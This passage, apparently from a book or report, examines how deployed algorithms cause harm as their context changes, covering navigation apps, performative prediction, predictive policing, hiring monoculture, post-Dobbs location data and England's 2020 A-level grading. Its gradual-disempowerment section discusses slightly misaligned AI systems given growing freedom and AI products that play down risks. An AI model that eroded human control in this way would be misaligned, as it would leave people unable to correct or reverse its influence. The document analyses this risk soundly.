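| Fall in the number of road segments in use, at full adoption | 12–14% | 4–7% | 10–14% |
| Share of emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full adoption | 18% to 36% | 10% to 26% | 26% to 34% |
| Carbon dioxide per vehicle | Lowest at 70–80% adoption | With Google Maps and TomTom, still 19–22% below the no-app level at full adoption | Lowest at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service |

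In Rome, the apps cut emissions at first, but past a certain level of adoption, four of the six services raised them above the level with no app. The increase was 9.1 per cent for Bing Maps and 0.5 per cent for TomTom's fastest-route setting. Milan had no such reversal. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the apps sent drivers in Milan to major roads with little traffic, but sent drivers in Rome to roads that were already busy. The harm in the two-road example is therefore possible on real street networks, but it depends on how much spare capacity the recommended roads have.

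TomTom's eco-routing setting, which accounts for fuel use, followed much the same pattern as the others. Choosing a low-emission route for each driver separately did not guarantee low emissions for the city.

The simulation probably makes the apps look worse than they are, because it used routes based on typical traffic rather than live conditions. No service could respond to a jam that its own advice had caused, whereas a live service would send some of those drivers elsewhere. Rerouting would not help in the two-road example, where B is never slower than A however full it gets, but it might help in Rome, where drivers have more routes to choose from.

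An earlier simulation of Salt Lake City, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), found more favourable results. Drivers who followed Google Maps cut their travel time by 6.5 per cent and their emissions by 1.7 per cent. The traffic data came from during the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier, and the paper predicts larger effects where congestion is worse. The Italian results suggest that this prediction may be wrong when most drivers use an app. Savings for the drivers who follow an app also do not show whether the city as a whole gains, as the middle rows of the two-road table illustrate.

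### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine learning usually assumes that a model has no effect on the data it will be used on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory for cases where it does. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default on a loan may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The theory uses θ (theta) for a model's settings. It replaces the usual fixed distribution of data, D, with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about a case z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

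PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, adjusting the model changes both its predictions and the world in which they come true or fail. The usual response to changing data is to retrain. If θₜ is the current model, retraining chooses the next one as follows:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *stable* if retraining returns the same model. It is *optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. These can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction.

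Their formulas also fit an invented lender, with default rates much higher than a real lender would accept. Half its applicants have weak credit records and half have strong ones. If everyone paid the same interest, 70 per cent of the weak group and 30 per cent of the strong group would default. But the lender charges more to people it considers risky, so its predictions affect how many people default. For every 10 percentage points that the predicted default rate is above 50 per cent, the true rate rises by 2 points, and for every 10 points below, it falls by 2.

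| Model | Predicted defaults (weak, strong) | Actual defaults (weak, strong) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the bank used predictions | 70%, 30% | 74%, 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75%, 25% | 75%, 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83%, 17% | 77%, 23% | 0.183 |

Retraining moves the prediction for the weak group from 70 to 74 per cent, then to 74.8, and eventually to 75, where it stays. The optimal model overstates the weak group's default rate and understates the strong group's. Its average error is still the lowest, because its exaggerated predictions push the groups' default rates further apart and make each borrower easier to predict.

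An auditor would find that the stable model's predictions match the results perfectly. But out of every 100 people with weak records, five default who would not have at a uniform interest rate, and five fewer default in the strong group. Stability means only that the bank has no reason to change its model given the data that model produces. It doesn't mean that borrowers are better off, or even that the bank has the best model available.

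An optimal model is no more guaranteed to benefit borrowers than a stable one, because their interests count only if someone includes them in the loss function. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes performative risk as the loss experienced by the decision maker, and warns that stable models can be far from optimal even by that measure. In the lending example, moving from the stable model to the optimal one improves the bank's predictions but raises defaults in the weak group again.

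### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the model's settings change by some amount, the distribution moves by at most ε times that amount, measured by how much probability has to shift and how far.
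- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of the best model. A larger γ makes the best model clearer.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.

Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. Under slightly different conditions on the loss, the stable and optimal models are also close together when ε is small, so the gap between them matters most when a system strongly affects the people it evaluates.

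If the data respond too strongly to the predictions, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid any road that an app forecasts will be jammed. The road stays clear, so the retrained app forecasts clear traffic, the drivers return and the road jams again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, repeats that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails, though it still may.

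The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. This leaves out changes with outside causes, such as the closing of a helpline, and lasting effects, such as a bankruptcy that makes a borrower a worse risk for years after the bank has lowered its rates.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring dataset, but they invented the rule for how applicants would change their details to get a better score, so the experiment illustrates the mathematics and is not evidence of how real borrowers behave. A bank that wants to use the convergence condition would have to estimate ε by finding out how its customers respond to different models.

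### Patrols that create crime records

A feedback loop can be harder to correct when a system receives data only from the places it chooses. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) examines software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers record the crimes they find, and those records help determine where police go next.

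Their simplest model is an urn containing red balls for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for crimes recorded in district B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of that colour. The officer finds crimes at the district's true rate, so the model does not assume prejudice or carelessness.

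If both districts have the same crime rate, patrols should divide equally between them. In the urn model, they instead settle at a random split that depends on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from all A to all B is equally likely. If the crime rates differ, patrols eventually go only to the district with more crime, even if A's rate is 10 per cent and B's is 11. The software then correctly identifies the district with more crime but sends it all the officers instead of slightly more than half.

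"Eventually" can mean a very long time. Leaving chance aside, each district's records grow in proportion to its crime rate and its share of patrols, so B's total grows as A's total to the power of 1.1. If both start with 100 records, the split reaches 60 to 40 when the urn holds about 14,000 records, and 90 to 10 when it holds more than three trillion. When crime rates are this close, a city's starting records matter far more in practice than the difference in crime.

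The loop runs faster when the districts differ more and when the system discards old data sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, and gave every ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7 per cent of patrols should have gone to the district with more crime, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

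Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols. When the simulation gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the error was smaller, but the patrols still did not settle at the correct split.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records from heavily patrolled districts more often. If 90 per cent of patrols go to district A and 10 per cent to district B, and the two have equal crime, officers will find nine times as many crimes in A. The software should then ignore 90 per cent of what they find in A and 10 per cent of what they find in B, which leaves equal numbers. The correction worked in the urn model, and it brought a version of PredPol, a commercial program then in use in Los Angeles and other cities, close to the correct split on average, though results varied widely between simulated runs.

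Only part of this evidence comes from real policing.

| Part of the Oakland study | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Crime records at the start | Real police data |
| True level of drug crime | Estimates from health surveys, applied to an artificial population |
| Where officers went and what they found | Simulation |

The study therefore explains how a loop can arise and what makes it worse, but it does not show how much of any city's patrol pattern came from such a loop. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols reduce crime in the district they visit, officers will find less there, which works against the loop. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed correction may fail if people in some districts report crimes less often than people in others.

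### One vendor, many employers

Widespread use of a system can also harm people even if the system is never retrained. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's software can apply elsewhere, but this helps less if other employers use the same software.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that take turns hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to everybody. Buying looks like the better choice for a single firm, but if all the firms buy, they share the ranking's mistakes and may hire weaker people than if each had used its own less accurate judgement.

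Applicants do not necessarily lose on average when firms share a ranking. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites another model, in which sharing can reduce the benefit to firms but increase the average benefit to applicants. But the average can hide a small group that every firm rejects. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls such repeated treatment "outcome homogenization" and proposes that it increases when systems share components. It notes that human managers with the same prejudices can also reject the same people.

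*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. It covers about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks or speed of thought, and a model for each position compared their play with that of the employer's current staff. On average, the software did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

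Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were not recommended for any of them. If every position had independently turned down 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. This comparison is rough because some positions reject more people than others. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for those differences and still found that more people were rejected from every position they applied to than chance would produce, whatever the number of applications.

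Some employers used exactly the same model, but this was rare among the positions people applied for. A more common reason was probably that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Poor results from one session could therefore affect a person's applications for most of a year, even when every position had its own model.

The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models to see whether anyone would be rejected by all of them. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants who applied somewhat more widely than they did in reality would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. Most people in the data applied for only one position screened by pymetrics.

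The evidence that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections is weaker. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, most of which probably did not share a screening system. Complete rejection was no more common there than expected by chance. But Kline and colleagues had made their applications about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so 156 careful employers working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. A fairer comparison would follow the same real people through shared and separate screening.

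An individual employer would have trouble detecting repeated rejection, because it can count the applicants its software turns down but does not know which of them were turned down everywhere else. Finding them requires data from many employers. Pooling data across positions, however, can hide unequal treatment. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 80 per cent threshold in US hiring guidance. When the researchers tested positions separately, 10.6 per cent of those with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

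### Gradual disempowerment

The widest version of the argument concerns whole institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system tries to seize power. The argument has six main claims:

1. Institutions such as markets and governments serve human interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
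2. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them because institutions need human workers, soldiers and officials.
3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI will follow those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when companies use economic power to change the law.
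6. In the end, people could lose so much influence that they could no longer secure even their basic needs, and they might be unable to reverse this.

Suppose a government raises most of its money from taxes on wages. Its ministers then have a practical reason to keep workers healthy and educated, even if they care little about the workers themselves. If companies replace most workers with AI and the government taxes the companies instead, that reason disappears. Yet each company's software has cut costs as its owner asked, and the tax office's software has collected the right amount. Each system would pass a test on its own, as the navigation app did when every driver was on road B.

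This argument is about a possible future. The version at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the word *Position* in its title, which marks it as a paper that defends a view. The argument's early claims are the easiest to accept, because governments and companies plainly depend on human work. The later claims need much stronger evidence, since institutions could become less responsive in some ways without ever reaching a state that people cannot reverse.

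### Objections to the argument

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, questions whether humanity as a whole would lose power if ordinary people lost their wages. People would still own companies and land. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the human owners of capital, and if they did earn wages, governments could tax them. People with money would also still decide which films, books and products succeed. According to the notes, power could nevertheless become concentrated in very few hands, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. The notes include a guess that well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely to disempower all humans than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is to occur.

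The disagreement depends partly on what "aligned" means. If it means doing what the developer or owner wants, a world full of aligned systems could still serve companies and ministries at the expense of most people. If it also means protecting the interests of humanity, gradual disempowerment would mean that the systems were not aligned. The same problem arose with the word "works" in the dispute over whether the housing office's software had failed.

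People without capital have little reason to be reassured by the objection, because a society in which a few thousand owners control everything is seriously harmful even if those owners are human. The objection is strongest against the sixth claim, because it is hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose control if they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen.

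The notes also argue that a slow process gives people time to understand the danger and respond, which is a real advantage over a sudden crisis. But noticing a problem is not always enough to solve it. When everyone is on road B, every driver can see the traffic, yet nobody can shorten their own journey by changing roads. According to the notes, only a few governments and companies would need to agree, and AI could help them do so. That depends on how strongly they are competing and whether they can check that others keep their promises.

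The most favourable version of the argument in the notes starts with about 20 leading AI companies whose systems are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. Firms that give these systems more freedom grow faster. People start to believe that giving them this freedom is acceptable, partly because the belief justifies what they are already doing. They also prefer AI products that play down the danger. Truthful advisers exist, but most people choose not to use them.

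In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises scenarios of this type on sociological grounds, because they include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that might slow or reverse the trend. They describe "a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although people have often organised against technologies that threatened them. Jedlička adds that people respond to their beliefs about a technology as well as to its measurable effects. Similarly, a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money.

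A forecast of disempowerment can therefore prove false because people believe it. If enough of them do, they may strike, vote for strict limits or refuse to use AI. The objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it does not make a good outcome more likely by the same amount, because Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, which could do harm before AI becomes very capable.

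### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three areas. The objections suggest what to look for on the other side.

| Area | Signs that people are losing influence | Signs that they are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages make up a smaller share of national income, and AI makes more large spending decisions without human review | Households replace lost wages with income from shares, pensions or public payments |
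| Culture | AI produces more of what people read and watch, and people rely on it more for company | People abandon products that make them unhappy, and companies change them |
| State | Laws become too complex for legislators to follow without AI, and elections have less effect on policy | Voters get governments to limit AI even when the limits are costly |

No single measure would settle the matter. Wages can fall as a share of income because of ordinary automation or weaker trade unions. AI could write most of a country's laws while elections still decided their aims. The most informative evidence would come from comparing places where AI had replaced many workers with otherwise similar places where it had not, to see whether governments in the first group had become less responsive to their residents.

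*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in individual users' real conversations with language models, such as a person acting on values that are not really their own. It distinguishes this from the deeper and more permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests how the first could lead to the second. If people who rely on AI in this way do more work for less money than others, employers will prefer them, and a growing share of important work will reflect values that nobody chose.

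## When laws, norms and values change

In the cases so far, the data, the users or the scale of use changed. A system can also become harmful while all three stay the same, because people no longer accept what its makers designed it to do, or because a government starts to punish something its records reveal. In Jackson's terms, the requirement itself is now wrong.

Laws and values can change separately. A legislature may ban something that most people approve of, and a practice may stay legal for decades after public opinion turns against it. A developer who follows only new legislation or only opinion polls will miss some of these changes.

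### Five kinds of value change

Engineers have methods for building values such as privacy or safety into a design, but they tend to decide which values matter only once, early in the project. In *Design for value change* (2018), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel classified the ways values can change after people adopt a system. He and his colleagues at Delft later described five kinds of change. The examples in the middle column come from *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023).

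| What changes | Example | In the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| A new value appears | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | Tenants start to expect an explanation of every automated ranking |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Studies linked noise from wind turbines to health problems nearby | The council decides that repairs should also cut carbon emissions |
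| Priorities change | Car designers gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists, and not only to passengers | Disabled tenants must come first |
| A value changes its meaning | People came to think of privacy as control of data more than as a room of one's own | "Fair" used to mean equal treatment for equal complaints, and now means equal treatment for equal damage |
| A value gets a new specification | The European Union outlawed battery cages for hens | A new rule sets the moisture reading at which a flat counts as damp |

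A new specification is the easiest of these changes to notice, because a regulation has a text and a date. The meaning of a requirement can change while every document stays the same. For example, the housing office's contract might require the supplier to treat tenants fairly, and would still say so after most people had stopped understanding "fairly" as the supplier did.

Researchers disagree about how fast values change. *Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) reviews several theories. Geert Hofstede, who studied national cultures, thought that cultural values take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values before adulthood, so societies change mainly as one generation replaces another. Other studies have found quicker shifts after terrorist attacks, the financial crisis and the COVID-19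 pandemic. If the slower theories are right about basic values, a five-year-old AI system is more likely to conflict with a new law or a change in how people rank their existing values than with an entirely new value.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people accept. Van de Poel cites the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri on "pluralistic ignorance", in which everyone follows a norm they dislike because they believe everyone else approves of it. In several countries, including Sudan and Burkina Faso, female genital cutting is more common than support for it in surveys. A company that counts how many users click "accept" could likewise mistake resignation for approval.

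Van de Poel also distinguishes whether values have changed from whether they have changed for the better. Surveys can help answer the first question, but not the second. The distinction matters to engineers because a team that updated its system to match every change in public opinion would have to make it harsher whenever the public became less tolerant.

### Designing for values that may change

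Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies for handling changes that come from outside the technology. An *adaptable* design is one that people can alter, such as software with settings for different preferences. *Flexibility in use* means people can use an unaltered product in different ways, as with a thermostat that they can also turn by hand. A design has *value robustness* if it stays good enough when people rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently.

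Suppose engineers score two designs out of ten under today's values and under two plausible alternatives. Design A scores 9, 3 and 3, and design B scores 7, 7 and 6. A team that considers only today's values would choose A. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest choosing the design with the best average across the sets of values, which is B, with 6.7 against 5. But a third design that scored 10, 10 and 1 would beat B with an average of 7, even though it would fail badly under one set of values and so not be "good enough" in the sense they intend. A team worried about serious harm should probably also look at each design's worst score.

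The strategies can also work against each other. A design may keep working in many physical conditions because its makers removed the settings that would have made it adaptable. Van Der Weij and colleagues support their proposals with examples and don't report trials, so it is unclear how well the strategies work in practice. Adaptability is limited for systems that store personal data, because a company can change its settings overnight but cannot recall copies of the data that it has already sold or handed to the police.

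### How a proper flow of data becomes improper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, in a 2004 article and a 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*. In her view, people who complain about a loss of privacy are usually objecting that information has moved in a way that breaks the norms of the setting in which they shared it, rather than asking for secrecy. Describing a flow of information takes five facts: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as confidentiality, payment or a court order.

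A patient who tells a doctor that she is pregnant expects the doctor to tell the nurse but not her employer. If the clinic starts selling its records to employers, the recipient and terms of the information flow change, so anyone who compares the old flow with the new one can see the breach. A breach is harder to see when all five facts about the flow stay the same but the surrounding norms or laws change.

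Nissenbaum treats existing norms as a starting point that can be overturned, and argues that people should also ask whether a flow of information serves the purposes of its setting. The purpose of health care is roughly to keep people well, so a flow that frightens patients away from doctors is bad even if it is customary and legal.

A phone might send its owner's location to a map company, which may keep the record for 18 months. If the owner visits an abortion clinic while abortion is legal, the record is sensitive but describes nothing that the police could investigate. If the state then bans abortion, the phone still sends the same information to the same company on the same terms, but the record is now possible evidence. The fear of leaving such a record may keep people from seeking care, including treatment for a miscarriage.

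A prosecutor could deny that this flow has become improper, arguing that companies have always had to give courts evidence of crimes and that the norm has not changed. Contextual integrity makes the disagreement more precise, since the two sides differ about the terms on which police may obtain health information. It does not settle who is right, because that depends partly on whether the ban itself is just.

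### Location and health data after Dobbs

On 24 June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion. The ruling overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right since 1973. About a dozen states soon had near-total bans. Polls showed that most Americans still thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases, so the law had moved much further than public opinion.

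The United States had no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but not most apps. The makers of period trackers and map software could therefore lawfully collect intimate data from users who agreed to their terms, and brokers could often sell it. In May 2022, after a draft of the Supreme Court's abortion ruling leaked, the news site Motherboard paid the broker SafeGraph just over $160 for a week of data on visits to more than 600 Planned Parenthood clinics. The data showed, in aggregate, where visitors had come from and how long they had stayed. SafeGraph then stopped selling data about family planning centres.

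Other companies changed their products after the ruling.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Google promised to delete visits to abortion clinics and other sensitive places from users' location history soon after each visit |
| September 2022 | Flo, a period tracker, introduced a mode that works without a name or email address |
| December 2023 | Google announced that it would keep location history on users' own phones, and delete it by default after three months instead of 18 |

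Google's first change depended on software recognising a clinic. In test results published in January 2024 by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group, Google still kept the clinic visit about half the time. The later change is stronger because a company cannot hand over a central record it does not hold, whatever the law forbids next. It is a good example of value robustness, although police can still search the phone.

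Federal agencies responded by adding privacy protections, one of which a court later removed. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, barred the data broker X-Mode and its successor from selling sensitive location data. In April 2024 the federal health department prohibited doctors and insurers from disclosing records for investigations into lawful reproductive care. A federal judge in Texas struck that rule down in June 2025. A hospital's record system that complied in 2023 therefore had to meet a new standard in 2024, which no longer applied after the ruling.

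The documented harm is narrower than many people feared in 2022. The best-known prosecution involved a mother and her teenage daughter in Nebraska. Police used a warrant to obtain their Facebook messages about abortion pills from Meta, and the mother received a two-year prison sentence in 2023. The case shows that ordinary messages can become evidence of an illegal abortion, but it doesn't show what *Dobbs* changed, because the abortion and the warrant both came before the ruling and Nebraska already banned abortion after 20 weeks.

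Brokers' data did reach people with whom patients would not have chosen to share it. Senator Ron Wyden reported in 2024 that an anti-abortion group had used location data to send advertisements to people who had visited any of about 600 Planned Parenthood clinics. That campaign also began before the ruling, and it aimed to persuade people rather than punish them. After the 2025 licence-plate search in Texas for a woman who had ended a pregnancy, sheriff's deputies asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said they could not, and most state bans exempt the patient.

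So far, evidence has come more often from people than from apps. The legal group If/When/How studied 61 cases between 2000 and 2020 in which police investigated or arrested someone over a self-managed abortion. Health workers had reported 39 per cent of the adults involved, and acquaintances 26 per cent. Those cases all predate *Dobbs*, and police do not always disclose how they found a suspect, so the use of location data may be undercounted. The deterrent effect is even harder to measure, because nobody records which patients stayed at home for fear that their phone data would be used against them.

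### How England calculated A-level grades in 2020

An aim can lose public support in days, even when a minister has approved it and a regulator has published it. A-levels are the exams that decide which university most 18-year-olds in England can attend. The government cancelled them on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic and asked for calculated grades with a distribution similar to other years. Ofqual, the exam regulator, designed the method and described it in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). It reasoned that universities and employers needed to trust a 2020 grade as much as a 2019 one.

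Teachers sent in two things for every student in every subject: the grade they thought the student would have achieved, and the student's rank within the school. Ofqual's model then predicted how many students at each school should get each grade:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent students who reached a given grade or better. The terms q and p are predictions based on students' earlier exam results, q for the class of 2020 and p for the school's previous classes. The last term, r, reduces the adjustment if some students' earlier results are missing.

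Ofqual gave the example of a school where 42.7 per cent of recent students had achieved a B or better. Based on students' earlier results, the expected figures were 38.3 per cent for those classes and 43.7 per cent for the 2020 class, and r was 0.89. The prediction for 2020 was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent. The school had 35 students, so the top 17 in the teachers' ranking received a B or better. The calculation did not use the teachers' proposed grades. A final step moved students near the boundaries up or down where a subject's national results needed adjusting.

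The formula explains the complaint that the model held back strong students at weak schools. Suppose nobody at a school had recently achieved the top grade, A*, and the new class's earlier results matched those of previous classes. Then c is zero and q equals p, so P is zero and nobody gets an A*, however good the best student is. The model could be wrong about that student even if it was right about most such schools.

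| Share of A-level grades | Teachers' proposals | Ofqual's model | 2019 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 13.9% | 8.9% | 7.7% |
| A or better | 37.7% | 27.6% | About 25% |
| B or better | 64.9% | 53.8% | 51.1% |

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000 of 718,276. It left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's proposal, but a student can lose a university place over one grade.

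Students received their results on 13 August and protested in the streets. On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model. Ofqual's *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) explained the new rule, which gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This put at least 37.7 per cent of grades at A or above and ended the attempt to match earlier years' results.

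### Whether the aim or the model was at fault

The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* attributes the withdrawal to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. Some of the faults were certainly technical, most clearly the treatment of small classes.

No statistical model can reliably predict the grades of four students, so Ofqual used only the teachers' grades for groups of up to about five and gave those grades some weight for groups of up to 15. Because teachers were mostly optimistic, small classes did better. In 2019, groups of 15 or fewer made up more than half of A-level classes but contained less than a fifth of the students. The share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in mathematics.

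Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points, from 43.9 to 48.6 per cent. At sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach large groups, it rose by 0.3 points. Ofqual wrote that such differences between types of school occur in a typical year, but its own table gives little support for this. Between 2018 and 2019, the share fell at all five main types, by between 1.1 and 1.9 points.

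Ofqual knew of the problem in advance. It could have lowered grades in large classes to offset the generous grades in small ones, but decided that this would be unfair to students in large classes. Its choice made national results higher than planned.

Ofqual could have solved this problem in two ways. It could have found a way to hold small classes to the same standard as large ones, which would have lowered even more of the teachers' grades. Or it could have used the teachers' grades for everyone, which is roughly what happened in the end and which meant abandoning the aim. The first option would have made the model technically better and removed the advantage of private schools, which was a justified grievance, but it would have disappointed more students. This suggests that much of the anger was about the aim itself, and that the public might have rejected the better model too. Roger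 Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told a parliamentary committee that September that the fundamental mistake had been to believe that the public would ever accept the plan.

If he was right, the flaw was present at release and the case is not a context shift. But exam boards had used similar statistical predictions for years to keep national results steady, with much less protest. In those years each student sat an exam, so a disappointing grade was at least a judgement on their own work. In 2020 Ofqual could meet the same aim only by marking some students down because of how others at their school had done. The aim had always rested on the assumption that students could show what they were able to do, and the pandemic made that assumption false five months before results day. The setting had therefore changed, and Ofqual could have recognised this before approving the model.

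The withdrawal also put some students at a disadvantage. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted what their students would achieve on a good day, but some schools had been stricter than others, and their students now competed for places against those with more generous teachers. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021) concluded that a public body's algorithm can now provoke a backlash "regardless of how 'right' the algorithm may be".

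### The dispute over a widening idea of safety

If standards can change like this, assessors need to know which one to apply. One group of critics wants the standard to stay narrow. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it has widened. They take the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that ideas about harm tend to expand. "Bullying", for instance, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child, and now also covers single incidents, adults and online messages.

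Safety engineers have traditionally called a system "safe" if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. According to Fearnley and Habli, the word has expanded in writing about AI to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as low mood or dependence on a chatbot. They attribute this largely to the technology, since a program that talks to millions of people can affect them in ways that a pressure valve cannot.

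Critics of the expansion say it overloads assurance. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that a 2023 international declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the expansion to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for people who had lost theirs. An assessor can check whether the housing office repairs dangerous boilers within two days, but two competent assessors could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence on whether its software promotes social justice.

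An assessor who can reject a system because it weakens democracy has to decide what democracy requires, though nobody elected the assessor to do so. Fearnley and Habli do not raise this objection, but they call the scope of safety "inherently political" because it affects which risks get funding, whose expertise counts and who regulates. The scope can also shrink when politics changes. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 whose remit included bias and effects on democracy. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

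The opposing view is that a narrow standard is just as political, only less visibly so. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that mathematics alone cannot make a vague idea of safety precise, because somebody has to choose what the system measures, what it optimises and who oversees it. The paper distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, where there is a right answer that more data can help a system learn, from *normative indeterminacy*, where people have not yet agreed on a standard and more data cannot settle the matter.

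Dobbe and colleagues also use an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in importance although neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The A-level dispute fits this description. If keeping grades comparable across years and giving each student the benefit of the doubt had been exactly equal in value, a slightly more accurate model would have settled the matter in favour of comparability. But few of the protesters would have dropped their objections because the model was slightly more accurate. In such cases, Dobbe and colleagues say, the people affected have to deliberate, and developers should treat dissent as a sign that the specification may be wrong.

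Each side concedes a good deal. Fearnley and Habli take no position on whether expanding the definition of safety is progress. They accept that deciding which risks are acceptable has always involved value judgements, that a very narrow definition may miss serious harm, and that a wider one can push developers to state exactly which harms they have considered. They ask people to say which meaning of safety they are using. Dobbe and colleagues accept that every AI system needs an agreed definition of what would make it safe, and that developers must eventually turn it into technical choices. They object to developers making those choices on behalf of everyone else, which is close to the critics' complaint about assessors.

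The A-level model is an awkward case for both. Its standard was narrow and measurable, and it came from an elected government, so no assessor had overstepped their authority. But Ofqual intended the model to preserve the existing attainment gaps between rich and poor students, which was a contestable choice. There was also public deliberation, through a consultation Ofqual held in April 2020, but respondents were commenting on principles four months before any student could see the resulting grades.

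## How engineers try to find and track social assumptions

The pandemic made an assumption behind Ofqual's grading model false months before results day. Engineers have methods for finding such assumptions before release and for checking afterwards whether they still hold. Researchers have tried the methods for finding assumptions on several AI systems, but there is much less experience with checking them after release.

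### A hazard analysis of the fraud screen

Engineers often look for danger by asking how each part of a system could break. That question helps little with the benefits agency's fraud screen, which still met its contract after honest people came to make up most of those it flagged. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which nothing has broken. Analysts who use STPA describe a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that give commands and receive information about the results. They work in four steps.

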